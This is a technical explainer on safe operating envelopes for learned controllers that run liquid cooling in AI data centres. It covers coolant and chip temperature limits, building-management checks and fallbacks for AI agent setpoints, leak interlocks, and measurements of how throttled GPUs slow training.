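# Safe operating envelopes for autonomous controllers in AI data centres

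## What a safe operating envelope is

A safe operating envelope is the range of conditions, bounded by upper or lower limits, within which equipment may run. In an AI data centre, these conditions include the temperature, flow and pressure of the coolant, the temperature of the chips and the power that the racks draw. The most important chips are accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the heavy computation for AI training and use. An accelerator that reaches a temperature limit lowers its clock speed to produce less heat (thermal throttling). If the temperature keeps rising, the chip shuts off.

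Most cooling plants use fixed rules and simple feedback loops to stay inside their envelope. Some operators now give part of this work to a learned controller, whose decisions come from a model or policy fitted to data, because it can run the plant on less energy. Such a controller may choose settings that the plant's designers never tried, so the limits on it need to hold for those settings too.

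### From the chip to the outside air

Traditional server racks draw 7 to 10 kW, and fans can cool them. AI racks draw 30 to more than 100 kW, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026), which is too much for air cooling. They usually use direct-to-chip liquid cooling instead, in which coolant (commonly water with 25% propylene glycol) runs through a metal cold plate on each processor.

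How hot the chip gets depends on the thermal resistance of the cold plate, which is the number of degrees by which the chip sits above the incoming coolant for each watt of heat. Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of direct-to-chip cold plate liquid cooling*, measured it on racks of electric heaters that imitate GPUs. Their definition, rearranged, gives:

chip temperature = temperature of the incoming coolant + heat × thermal resistance

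As an illustration, a 1,000 W chip cooled by a plate with a thermal resistance of 0.03 °C per watt runs 30 °C above its coolant, so coolant at 45 °C means a chip at 75 °C. Each degree added to the coolant adds a degree to the chip. A jump in workload also heats the chip, even if the coolant temperature stays the same. In the cooling loops that Heydari and colleagues tested, coolant warmed as it passed through one plate before reaching a second, so identical heaters under the same load ran at different temperatures. A limit on coolant temperature therefore has to be low enough for the chip in the worst position.

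The first controller in the chain is inside the chip. It throttles the chip using on-chip temperature sensors, without needing a signal from the cooling plant.

Warm coolant flows from the cold plates to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which has pumps, valves and a heat exchanger that passes heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. Sty, in *Designing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 column for mechanical engineers, describes the CDU's role as regulating flow, temperature and pressure within the equipment manufacturer's recommendations. Its built-in controller adjusts the pump speed and a valve on the building side within seconds, mainly to hold the supply temperature, which is the temperature of the coolant as it enters the racks. Racks on the same CDU share its limited pumping capacity. The model in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data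 Centers* (2026) has six racks on one CDU, and their combined flow cannot exceed what the CDU can deliver.

Some heat escapes into the room air and never reaches the CDU. In a test of a 53 kW rack, Heydari and colleagues found that the liquid captured 94% of the heat, so a hall of such racks still needs some air cooling. NVIDIA's Rubin servers have no fans and put all their heat into the liquid, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Coolant enters those servers at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C.

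The building loop carries the heat to chillers, to cooling towers that evaporate water, or to dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators. An on-site building management system (BMS) controls the chillers, pumps and valves by programmed rules. The building loop responds over minutes, because large volumes of water change temperature slowly and chillers take time to start. Sty notes that designers give the rack loop enough volume to absorb a temperature rise while the central plant responds, sometimes by adding a small storage tank.

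*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with learned controllers at two points in this chain. Frontier has 25 pairs of CDUs and racks, which pass their heat to a central hot-water loop and then to cooling towers. At the racks, a learned controller chooses the supply temperature setpoint, the pump flow and the opening of the valves that divide coolant among groups of servers. At the towers, another chooses the temperature setpoint for the water coming back from them. A setpoint is the target value that a lower-level control loop is meant to hold, so both learned controllers depend on simpler loops to reach the temperatures they choose.

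### The heat balance, and how quickly it shifts

A single equation links heat, flow and temperature along the whole chain:

temperature rise = heat / (mass flow × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water. A 120 kW rack cooled by 2 kg/s of water therefore warms the water by 120,000 / (2 × 4,186), or about 14.3 °C. Halving the flow to 1 kg/s doubles the rise to about 28.7 °C. Water that enters at 45 °C would leave at about 59 °C at the higher flow and 74 °C at the lower.

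Manufacturers' figures follow the same arithmetic. Trane Technologies (2026) rates its one-megawatt CDU at 1,004 kW for a flow of 1,500 litres a minute and a 10 °C rise. Pure water would carry about 1,050 kW under the same conditions, but the unit runs on a 25% glycol mixture, which holds slightly less heat.

The equation describes a steady state. The more metal and liquid there is to warm up, the more slowly the temperature moves towards a new steady state. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation* uses a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for eight GPUs with their cold plates, manifold and water. If those GPUs produced 700 W each and the coolant stopped removing heat, the whole mass would warm by almost half a degree a second, or 14 °C in 30 seconds. The chips would warm faster than average because they produce the heat.

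Measurements suggest a similar time scale. A call for research proposals from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, which closed in December 2025, gives thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers, while liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. Those liquid-cooled servers were rated at no more than 160 W, and a single modern GPU draws several times that, so modern servers may throttle sooner. Vertiv, a manufacturer of power and cooling equipment, claims that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second once the pumps stop. Vertiv made the claim while promoting backup power for cooling systems, so it is best treated as a warning until independent tests confirm it.

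Ordinary workloads can also change the temperature quickly. GPU utilisation can swing between 30% and 100% within seconds, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for data-centre management software. If power were proportional to utilisation, the 120 kW rack would jump from 36 kW to full load, and at a constant coolant flow of 2 kg/s, the coolant's temperature rise across the rack would increase from 4.3 °C to 14.3 °C.

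A supervisory controller often acts far more slowly than this. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives 15 minutes as a typical interval between a controller's decisions in an air-cooled hall. A controller on that schedule can prepare for a 30-second event only by leaving enough margin, which is the distance between the normal operating point and a limit.

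### Limits on both sides

Operators sometimes talk about the envelope as if it were a maximum temperature. It has lower limits as well, and it covers more than temperature:

- Coolant that is too hot leaves the chips too little room below their own limits, and they throttle. Published limits differ by equipment class and by manufacturer.
- Coolant that is too cold makes moisture condense on pipes and plates. This happens below the dew point, which depends on the air in the room: at 24 °C and 60% relative humidity it is about 16 °C. The CDU should keep the supply temperature above it, as Vertiv's *Overview of Coolant Distribution Units (CDUs) in Data Centers* explains.
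- Too little flow overheats the chips, as the heat balance shows. Too much wastes pump power and can wear pipes and fittings.
- High pressure strains hoses and joints, where a leak can damage equipment and stop work. Low pressure can let vapour form at the pump inlet and damage the pump.
- A temperature may also change too fast, even between two acceptable values. For direct-to-chip systems ASHRAE found no published data on the acceptable rate of rise after a failure, so an operator has no common figure to put here.

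These limits also depend on one another. A supply temperature of 45 °C may be safe at full flow but unsafe at half flow, because the cold plates transfer heat less well and the coolant warms more as it passes through the rack. The dew-point limit changes with the room's humidity. A fixed minimum and maximum for each quantity will therefore either exclude some safe combinations or allow some unsafe ones.

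### What can be checked before a command goes out

An action limit restricts what the controller may command. Software can check each command against the limit and reject or trim it before any equipment responds. A state limit restricts a condition of the plant, such as coolant temperature. When the controller chooses a command, it can only predict whether the plant will stay within that limit.

The simulated hall of Wang and colleagues has both kinds of limit. The controller sets the temperature and flow of the supply air, and the action limits are a minimum temperature of 10 °C and a maximum flow of 15 kg/s. The state limit is that the air in the hot part of the hall must stay at or below 32 °C. Whether it does depends on both the command and the heat the servers will produce over the next 15 minutes, which nobody knows in advance.

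A controller can therefore stay within every action limit and still break a state limit. Suppose a plant allows supply temperatures up to 45 °C and flows down to 1 kg/s. A command for 45 °C and 1 kg/s is within both limits, but with the 120 kW rack it produces the 74 °C return water calculated above.

In *LC-Opt*, the structure of the controller guarantees that the valve openings lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It does not guarantee that server temperatures stay between 20 and 40 °C. Naug and colleagues report the share of time spent in that range, which is a useful score.

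### Penalties and enforced limits

Designers can put a limit into the training objective as a penalty, which makes it a soft constraint. The controller can then offset the points it loses for exceeding the limit with points it gains for saving energy. Suppose it loses one point for each degree above the limit and gains one for each 10 kW saved. A setting that saves 30 kW by running two degrees too hot gains one point overall, so training will favour it. A heavier penalty would change that result, but only for conditions that the controller encountered in training.

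Wang and colleagues also object that a controller that learns from penalties has to enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid them, which makes this approach poorly suited to a working data centre.

A hard constraint cannot be relaxed to save energy. A component outside the learned controller enforces it, such as a safety filter that checks each command and changes or replaces any that would break a limit. Enforcing a limit on a state such as temperature still relies on prediction, so Wang and colleagues require their temperature limit to hold with high probability. Penalties remain useful alongside a hard constraint because a controller that has learned to stay away from the limit will need fewer corrections.

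### The main types of controller

A PID controller is the standard feedback controller. It acts on the present error, the error's accumulation over time and its rate of change. It needs no model of the plant, and engineers understand it well, but it responds only after an error appears. A poorly tuned one overshoots, letting the temperature rise above its setpoint before bringing it back. PID controllers can also perform poorly outside their usual range. Engineers presenting at InterPACK, a conference on electronics packaging, reported large swings in a 450 kW CDU's supply temperature at very low loads. They combined valve control and PID settings to hold the temperature within 0.5 °C.

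Model-predictive control uses a model of the plant to forecast the effect of possible commands over the next minutes or hours. It picks the best sequence of commands, applies the first step and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Its designer can write state limits directly into the calculation but doesn't have to. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier data-centre controller of this type that did not explicitly address the temperature limit. If the model is wrong, the forecasts will be wrong too.

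Reinforcement learning finds a policy (a rule that turns measurements into commands) by trying actions and collecting rewards, and it may need a great many tries. Wang and colleagues cite a building-control example with 500,000 interactions, which would take about 14 years at one decision every 15 minutes. Developers therefore tend to train in simulation first. Meta built a physics-based simulator for training, to avoid experiments on a live data centre, and now uses the approach across its air-cooled sites.

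Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of past operation, which avoids the danger of experimenting on the plant during training. But a well-run plant's records contain few examples of conditions near the limits and none beyond them, so the policy has the least evidence where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Why saving energy leads to the hot edge

Warmer coolant is cheaper to produce. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that raising a chiller plant's temperature by one degree cuts cooling energy costs by about 4%, and in a mild climate water at 45 °C may need no chiller at all. Pump power falls roughly with the cube of flow, so cutting flow by 20% saves about half of it. Both changes make the chips hotter. A controller rewarded for saving energy will keep warming the coolant and slowing the pumps until a penalty or an enforced limit stops it, because unused thermal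 margin lowers its reward.

In *LC-Opt*, for example, the tower controller's reward is the negative of the towers' power consumption and does not include temperature. The other controller is responsible for keeping the servers cool.

A controller has less incentive to supply warmer air if its reward counts all of the facility's power. In the air-cooled hall that Wang and colleagues studied, the learned controller chose colder supply air than the conventional one did, because the servers' fans then turned more slowly and used less electricity. Colder air does not bring that saving in racks without fans.

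If a learned controller sets the coolant temperature too high, a safety filter may reject the command, a simpler, trusted fallback controller may take over, or an interlock may intervene. An interlock is a fixed rule in hardware or local control that stops or blocks equipment when a condition is met. If none of these acts in time, the chips will throttle, which protects the silicon but slows the computation. Not every plant has all of these layers, and some layers are too slow for a fault that develops in seconds. Evidence that a learned controller is safe must therefore show which layer enforces the limit when the controller is wrong.

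## What standards and manufacturers specify

ASHRAE publishes temperature classes for air and water that any manufacturer can adopt. Manufacturers publish limits for their own servers, and each site adds its own limits in the coolant distribution unit (CDU) and the building management system. A learned controller has to stay within all of these limits at once.

### Air classes and water classes

Each ASHRAE air class has an allowable temperature range, in which the equipment must work, and a narrower recommended range, in which operators should normally keep the room. ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021) lists an allowable range of 15 to 25 °C and a recommended range of 18 to 22 °C for H1, a class for dense air-cooled servers. A controller could treat the recommended range as its normal limits and hand over to a fallback controller before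 the air leaves the allowable range.

Class A3 allows a much wider range of conditions. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* apply it to a water-cooled system with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The system can run in room air at 5 to 40 °C, with a relative humidity of 8% to 85% and a dew point of up to 24 °C. Above an altitude of 900 m, the maximum air temperature falls by 1 °C for every 175 m, so at 1,600 m it is 36 °C.

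Air limits still apply to many liquid-cooled racks. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. A controller that manages only the coolant could keep the GPUs cool while the hall became too hot for the rack's air-cooled parts.

ASHRAE's water classes apply to the building's water as it enters the CDU or other cooling equipment. In 2021 ASHRAE renamed them after their upper limits in degrees Celsius: W17, W27, W32, W40 and W45, with W+ for anything hotter. Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* explains that W40 was new, that several manufacturers were designing systems for water at about 40 °C, and that few systems could run consistently above 45 °C.

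All the water classes have a lower limit of 2 °C, but coolant that cold would cause condensation at the racks. The upper limits don't apply to the rack coolant either, because heat crosses the CDU's heat exchanger only if the building's water is colder than the coolant. If the exchanger needs a 5 °C difference, supplying coolant at 45 °C requires building water at 40 °C or below.

ASHRAE also tightened its class requirements. To belong to a class, a server must now deliver full performance over the whole range, provided nothing has failed. A server that throttles in normal operation with water at 44 °C therefore doesn't qualify for W45. The requirement doesn't cover what happens after a failure, such as a pump stopping.

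### NVIDIA's coolant limits

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized computer with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace processors. QCT (2025), a server manufacturer that sells a cooling unit for it, specifies a maximum inlet temperature of 45 °C, a maximum return temperature of 65 °C and a flow of up to 130 litres a minute.

The two temperature limits together imply a minimum flow, because the coolant may warm by no more than the difference between them. If the rack puts 118 kW into its coolant, Lenovo's figure for the later GB300 version, pure water entering at 45 °C must flow at 1.41 kg/s or more, or about 85 litres a minute. Water entering at 35 °C needs about 56 litres a minute. A glycol mixture would need slightly more. The real minimum may be higher still, because a chip can overheat before the return water reaches 65 °C.

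Lenovo publishes the required water flow for its GB200 trays, which use a four-GPU board. Each tray needs 4.4 litres a minute when the water enters at 27 °C, 4.8 at 32 °C, 6.0 at 40 °C and 7.0 at 45 °C. A full enclosure of eight trays and four power conversion units needs 43.2 litres a minute at 27 °C and 69.6 at 45 °C. Over the same range, the pressure drop across the enclosure rises from 0.38 to 0.93 bar. Pumping power is flow times pressure drop, so it roughly quadruples, from 27 to 108 watts before pump losses.

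The required flow rises with the water temperature, so a controller should raise the flow before it warms the coolant. When it cools the coolant, it should wait for the temperature to fall before slowing the pumps.

Lenovo's specifications allow water as cold as 27 °C and a dew point as high as 24 °C. In a room at that dew point, moisture could begin to condense on the pipes if a controller let 27 °C water fall 3 °C below its setpoint.

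The 45 °C maximum for NVIDIA's Rubin generation is no higher than the one QCT gives for the GB200 rack. However, the coolant must remove more heat because the new systems use double the power, as Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) points out. NVIDIA states that Rubin processors keep their full performance at 45 °C because the cold plates hold them within validated limits. This manufacturer's claim depends on the cold plates receiving the intended flow. NVIDIA also expects some sites to need chillers for about 1% of the year, so a controller there must be able to start them in time.

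### What a chip does as it heats up

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, lets operators read a GPU's current temperature, the thresholds at which the chip reacts and, on newer chips, how many degrees remain before the nearest slowdown threshold. This margin is more useful to a cooling controller than the temperature alone, because thresholds differ between GPU models.

A user's post in *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the thresholds for one workstation card, the A4000. Its target temperature is 90 °C, its maximum operating temperature 98 °C, its slowdown temperature 100 °C and its shutdown temperature 103 °C. Data-centre accelerators have their own values, but the card's figures illustrate the sequence:

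1. As the chip warms towards its maximum operating temperature, the margin shrinks. Nothing has slowed down yet, so a cooling controller can still prevent any loss of performance.
2. At the maximum operating temperature, software thermal slowdown begins. It lowers the clocks enough to keep both the GPU and its memory within their limits, as NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* explains. The memory has a limit of its own, so hot memory can slow a GPU whose core is cool enough.
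3. If the temperature still rises to the slowdown threshold, hardware thermal slowdown cuts the core clocks by a factor of two or more. A chip running at 1,800 MHz would drop to 900 MHz or below.
4. At the shutdown temperature the chip turns off, and any work it has not saved is lost.

The A4000 shuts down only 5 °C above its maximum operating temperature. Without coolant flow, a GPU heating at the half a degree per second calculated earlier would rise that much in about 10 seconds if it did not throttle.

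One hot chip can also slow others. NVIDIA's sync boost feature runs every GPU in a group at the highest clock speed that all of them can reach.

### Telling heat from power limits

A GPU may also lower its clocks to stay within a power limit, even when cooling is adequate. An operator can set a power cap to fit more equipment onto the same electrical supply. NVIDIA reports one case in which a data centre ran at 85% of its power and lost only 7% of its throughput. Lowering the cap also reduces heat, which helps keep chips within their thermal limits.

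The hardware can also cut clocks for electrical reasons. A power supply can send a "power brake" signal that reduces the core clocks by a factor of two or more, and a separate protection lowers them when the chip draws too much power.

NVML reports these causes separately, but it also has a general hardware-slowdown signal that covers heat, the power brake and excessive power draw. The general signal may also appear during an ordinary clock change. In another forum thread, *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*, a user posted readings in which the general signal was active but the thermal one was not.

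If a learned controller's developers count every hardware slowdown as a cooling failure, the controller may learn to overcool the plant in response to electrical faults. The developers need to use the specific thermal signals instead.

### Limits at the CDU and in the building

The QCT CDU for the GB200 rack measures coolant temperature and pressure, checks for high and low coolant levels, and has two leak sensors. It can have three pumps, one of them a spare. A low level or falling pressure can warn of lost coolant before the temperature rises. An alarm only informs someone, so protection depends on how the CDU or BMS responds, for example by starting the spare pump.

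NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* puts the BMS between an AI agent and the CDUs. The agent calculates a supply temperature for each CDU and sends it to the BMS as a request, and the BMS decides whether to apply it. NVIDIA strongly recommends that the BMS check each request against a minimum, a maximum and a limit on the rate of change, and return to a safe default if the request is out of range.

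These checks are action limits, and NVIDIA leaves their values to the site. The BMS can also enforce state limits by removing the agent from control when a measured quantity, such as a temperature, goes out of range. It then signals the change to the agent, whose requests no longer have any effect.

The agent also sends a timestamp, called a "heartbeat", every 10 seconds. If the heartbeats stop, the BMS should return to its default control strategy after a delay that the site chooses. This detects an agent that has crashed or lost its connection, but not one that is still running and sending bad requests.

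Communication between the two is too slow and unreliable to serve as emergency protection. The system sends each sensor reading once, without confirming that it arrived, and repeats an unchanged reading every 100 seconds. If a message is lost and the reading then holds steady, the agent may work from an old value for up to 100 seconds, which is long enough for servers that have lost coolant flow to start throttling.

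### Leaks and emergency power-off

NVIDIA Mission Control, the company's software for running AI clusters, handles leaks together with the BMS. The GB200 and GB300 racks have leak sensors inside the server trays, along the rack's pipes, and around the CDUs and the pipes that connect them. NVIDIA recommends a different response at each level:

- For a leak in a compute tray, the tray's own management controller starts a shutdown timer. Mission Control turns off a leaking switch tray, which holds networking equipment.
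- For a leak in a rack that the BMS detects, the BMS opens the rack's circuit breakers and closes its coolant valves. If Mission Control detects the leak, it first cuts the output of the rack's power supplies and then notifies the BMS.
- For a leak that affects a row of racks, the BMS cuts power to the whole row and shuts down its CDU.

A rack's power has to be shut off before its coolant, because closing the valves at full load would cause the loss of flow that makes the chips overheat.

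The size of the response also depends on how many devices are leaking. The default policy in NVIDIA's Mission Control manual (2025) turns off one or two leaking devices individually, but cuts power and coolant to the whole rack when three devices in it are leaking. Wider rules begin at five leaking devices in a row of racks, seven in a room and eleven in a building. Administrators can edit or delete these rules.

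Emergency power-off is the last resort. A person presses a button that disconnects power to a room or group of equipment. This removes the source of heat but stops all the computing there at once, and it relies on someone noticing the danger in time.

| Limit or event | Sensor | Response time | Action | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum operating temperature of GPU or memory | Inside the GPU and memory | Not specified by NVML | Software lowers the clocks | NVIDIA sets the maximum; users of some cards can adjust a separate target temperature |
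| GPU slowdown temperature | Inside the GPU | Not specified by NVML | Hardware cuts core clocks by a factor of two or more | NVIDIA |
| GPU shutdown temperature | Inside the GPU | Not specified by NVML | GPU turns off | NVIDIA |
| GPU power cap | Power sensor on the GPU board | Not specified by NVML | Software lowers the clocks | Cluster administrator, within the card's range |
| CDU temperature, pressure or coolant level | Inside the CDU | Depends on the unit | Alarm, and on some units a change of pump | CDU manufacturer and site engineers |
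| Range and rate of change of requested setpoint | None needed for the range; the BMS checks the request | Before the BMS applies the request | BMS rejects the request or uses a safe default | BMS contractor and site operator |
| Loss of contact with the AI agent | Heartbeat every 10 seconds | Delay chosen by the site | BMS returns to default control | BMS contractor and site operator |
| Leak in a compute tray | Near the cold plates and inner manifold | Length of the shutdown timer | Tray turns off | Cluster administrator, for Mission Control's rules |
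| Leak in a rack | Leak-sensing ropes and spot sensors | No figure in NVIDIA's guidance | Breakers open and coolant valves close | BMS contractor and cluster administrator |
| Emergency power-off | A person | Depends on the person | Equipment in the area loses power | Site's electrical engineers |

### Which layers are independent

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, calls for a plant's protective system to be separate from its ordinary control system, so that a fault in the controls cannot also disable the protection. Data centres are outside the standard's intended scope, but the principle applies equally well to them.

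A protective function has three parts: a sensor, the logic that decides when to act, and the device that acts, such as a valve or breaker. Sharing any of them with the controller can undo the protection. Suppose a learned controller sends one dangerous command a year, and an interlock fails to stop one in 100 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100 years. But if the controller and interlock share a temperature sensor that reads too low once in ten years, that fault alone could cause a breach every ten years.

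The chip's thermal protection comes closest to meeting the principle. The cooling controller cannot change the protection's sensors, its logic or the clocks it acts on. However, the protection covers only the chip and cannot prevent condensation, a burst hose or the loss of computing time from throttling.

The BMS checks are only partly independent of the AI agent. Their logic is separate, so they can stop an extreme request whatever caused it, but the agent and the BMS rely on the same temperature readings. If the CDU's supply sensor reads 3 °C too low, the CDU could hold the coolant at 48 °C while both receive a reading of 45 °C. CDU alarms have the same weakness if they share a sensor with the CDU's control loop. The default strategy also uses the same pumps and valves as the agent, so it cannot correct a jammed valve. A separate temperature sensor, wired to a device that can cut the racks'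 power without going through the BMS, would provide stronger protection.

Leak protection is largely independent of the cooling controller because it has its own sensors and can cut power through breakers that the controller does not need to operate. However, some leak responses need a working connection between Mission Control and the BMS. Emergency power-off is independent if its wiring bypasses the control software.

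Independence also depends on permissions. A limit offers little protection if the learned controller, or anyone who has taken control of it, can change the limit. NVIDIA's guide therefore tells sites to restrict each outside system to sending its own values and to enforce this in the message system.

### From documents to a working site

None of these documents can prove that a particular site has the right limits, measures them correctly and enforces them. NVIDIA only recommends its checks on AI requests, so a site could connect an agent without them. A site may also implement a good design incorrectly. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure and Liquid-cooled Controls Design* (2025), a sponsored article, promotes a validated design for GB200 and GB300 halls, but that validation does not cover the wiring and settings of each hall that uses the design.

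The leak rules are similarly unclear. NVIDIA (2026) notes in its description of Mission Control that the sequence of responses depends on the policies each site configures. The manual is also inconsistent about the default. Its table starts the rack rule at three leaking devices, but its explanation gives the threshold as "more than 3". An operator would have to test the system to find out which applies.

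Software faults can also stop a correctly written rule from working. In the release notes for Mission Control 2.1.0, NVIDIA warned that leak detection on GB300 racks might fail in certain configurations and affect the rules for switch trays. It released the software without fixing the problem.

Sensor records also need interpretation. NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows four past events, all classed as large leaks, that cleared after 37 to 108 seconds. The log doesn't show whether any liquid had escaped. The forum user reported hardware thermal slowdown on the A4000 card at 90 °C, although the listed slowdown threshold was 100 °C. Another part of the card may have been hotter than the displayed temperature, but the post doesn't establish the cause.

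Operators can find some errors by comparing independent measurements. In a sample reading from the Mission Control manual, coolant enters a rack at 26.03 °C and leaves at 30.78 °C, flowing at 70.9 litres a minute. If the coolant is water, it removes about 23.5 kW of heat. If the rack's electrical meter showed 60 kW at the same time, either air would be removing the other 36.5 kW or one of the readings would be wrong.

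Other faults appear only when someone deliberately tests the protection. Before giving a learned controller access to the plant, engineers can send the BMS a setpoint above its maximum, stop the heartbeat and feed a false high temperature into an interlock. They should record what the valves, pumps and breakers do and how long they take, and repeat the tests after any change to the software, sensors or limits.

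## What measurements show about throttled accelerators

A throttled accelerator does its own work more slowly and can also hold up every other accelerator on the same job. The second effect is usually larger, because training a big model makes thousands of GPUs depend on each other's progress. Published measurements show how this happens and give some idea of the size of the slowdown, but few come from liquid-cooled racks.

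### How one hot chip slows a whole job

In each training step, every GPU processes its share of the work, and the GPUs then combine their results. None of them can start the next step until the slowest GPU, known as a straggler, has finished. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single straggler can slow thousands of other GPUs and often looks like a slow network connection.

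If computation takes up the whole step, the slowest clock determines the step time:

step time = normal step time × normal clock speed / clock speed of the slowest GPU

With one GPU at 80% of its normal clock, each step takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as long, and the healthy GPUs spend a fifth of it waiting. Steps with a lot of communication slow down less, because a lower clock mainly slows computation. If computation made up 60% of the normal step, the same throttling would make the step 0.6 / 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.15 times as long.

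Rare throttling adds up in a large job. Suppose each of 1,024 GPUs throttles in 0.1% of steps, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them throttles in a given step is:

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64

About 64% of steps therefore run slowly. If each of those steps lasts 25% longer, training takes about 16% longer, although the average clock speed across the cluster falls by only 0.02%.

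Real GPUs share coolant and power, so they don't throttle independently. The same 0.1% average could come from one badly cooled GPU that always throttles, which would slow every step, or from a cooling fault that makes all 1,024 GPUs throttle together, which would slow only 0.1% of steps. Operators therefore need to count the steps in which any GPU throttled. A learned controller that keeps the average chip temperature low may still leave a job running at the speed of its hottest chip.

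### Hot and cool GPUs in the same server

*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recorded temperature, power and clock speed on three clusters during training. One had 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, one had 64 NVIDIA H100s, and one had 16 AMD MI250 packages, which software treats as 32 GPUs. The NVIDIA clusters trained models with up to 175 billion parameters, and the AMD cluster trained smaller versions. The measurements exclude the first ten steps of each run to give temperatures time to settle.

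Fans push air through these servers from front to back, so the rear GPUs receive air that the front ones have already warmed. In the H200 cluster, the rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter (about 76 °C if the front ones were at 60 °C). In the AMD servers, two logical GPUs in the same package could differ by 5 to 10 °C. The differences persisted throughout training, and the hotter GPUs throttled more.

Go and colleagues show throttling in heatmaps that scale each row from 0 for the least throttled GPU to 1 for the most throttled. The heatmaps identify the GPUs that slowed down, but a value of 1 could mean a large or small loss of clock speed. The study is therefore good evidence that a GPU's position in the server affects throttling, but weaker evidence of how much the heat slowed training.

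Software settings also changed the heat. A microbatch is the group of training examples that a GPU processes at once. On the NVIDIA clusters, larger microbatches raised peak power and temperature whether or not they made training faster. The effect on speed depended on how the engineers had divided the model among the GPUs:

- Where eight GPUs shared the work of each layer and the servers also shared out the model's stored data, raising the microbatch from 1 to 4 made steps more than three times faster.
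- Where the model formed a long pipeline, with each group of GPUs handling a few layers and passing results on, larger microbatches sharply reduced efficiency. The average clock speed rose at the same time, because the GPUs worked in bursts with idle gaps between them.

On the AMD cluster, larger microbatches generally helped, because the GPUs ran out of memory before they became hot enough to throttle. A cooling controller fitted to records from one training job may therefore encounter higher peaks when engineers change a software setting, even with the same racks and model.

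### The "Lit Silicon" effect

In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) examined how a hot GPU affects its neighbours within a single server. They used two servers, each with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, and trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, giving every GPU identical work. In a sample of four GPUs from one server, the highest temperature reading was 15.5% above the lowest, and the fastest clock was 6.2% above the slowest.

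To save time, training software exchanges data between GPUs while they compute. This overlap makes the effect of a hot GPU harder to see:

1. The cooler GPUs finish their first computations early and begin an exchange of data.
2. The exchange cannot finish until the hottest GPU joins it. Meanwhile, the cooler GPUs move on to their next computations.
3. The unfinished exchange uses part of each cooler GPU's computing and memory capacity, so those computations run more slowly.
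4. The cooler GPUs stop gaining ground, and at the end of the step they wait for the hottest one.

On some operations the straggler, which was the hottest GPU, ran 1.5 times as fast as the others because it had less communication running at the same time. An engineer who timed only those operations would wrongly conclude that it was the fastest GPU. Its lower clock still determined how long the whole step took.

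Kurzynski and colleagues corrected the imbalance by changing each GPU's power cap. When they lowered the caps on the cooler GPUs, average GPU power fell by 4% and throughput stayed almost the same. When they moved power from the cooler GPUs to the hotter ones, throughput rose by 3% at the same total GPU power. Giving the GPUs some of the CPUs' unused power raised throughput by 4%, or by 6% when the starting cap was 550 W. The headline 6% performance gain and 4% power reduction come from different settings, so an operator cannot get both at once.

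Heat can slow a chip before it reaches its temperature limit. A hotter chip leaks more current, so it uses more power for the same work. If a GPU with a 700 W cap loses an extra 30 W to leakage, it has 30 W less for computation and must lower its clock to stay under the cap. Raising the hottest chip's cap restores some speed but makes the chip hotter, which leaves less thermal margin. Lowering the caps on the cool chips is safer for the cooling system because it reduces the total heat.

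Heat doesn't explain all the variation in speed. The slowest of the four sampled GPUs was only the second hottest, and the researchers suggest that differences in manufacture and clock management also contribute. They tested only single servers with one type of GPU. One of the researchers works for AMD, which funded the study. Their mathematical model predicted throughput gains of 6% and 10%, but they measured 3% and 4%, so the measurements are a better guide to what other sites might gain.

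### Coolant temperature and computing speed

The most useful measurement for a learned cooling controller would be throughput at different coolant temperatures and flows. Engineers would run the same job on a rack while raising the supply temperature in steps, then repeat the test at lower flows. There appears to be no published test of this kind for current racks such as the GB200 NVL72. Operators can find the manufacturer's 45 °C limit, but not public data on how much throughput the rack loses above or below it.

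*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest comparison, a two-hour stress test of a liquid-cooled server and an air-cooled one, each with eight H100 GPUs. The liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50 °C and averaged 54 trillion operations a second each, about 17% more than the air-cooled GPUs, which ran at 54 to 72 °C and averaged 46 trillion.

Liquid cooling also helped with real workloads, though less clearly. Latif and colleagues report that all the language and video models they trained had higher throughput on the liquid-cooled server and took the same time or less to train. That server drew 1 to 1.5 kW less power, partly because it needed four fans instead of eight.

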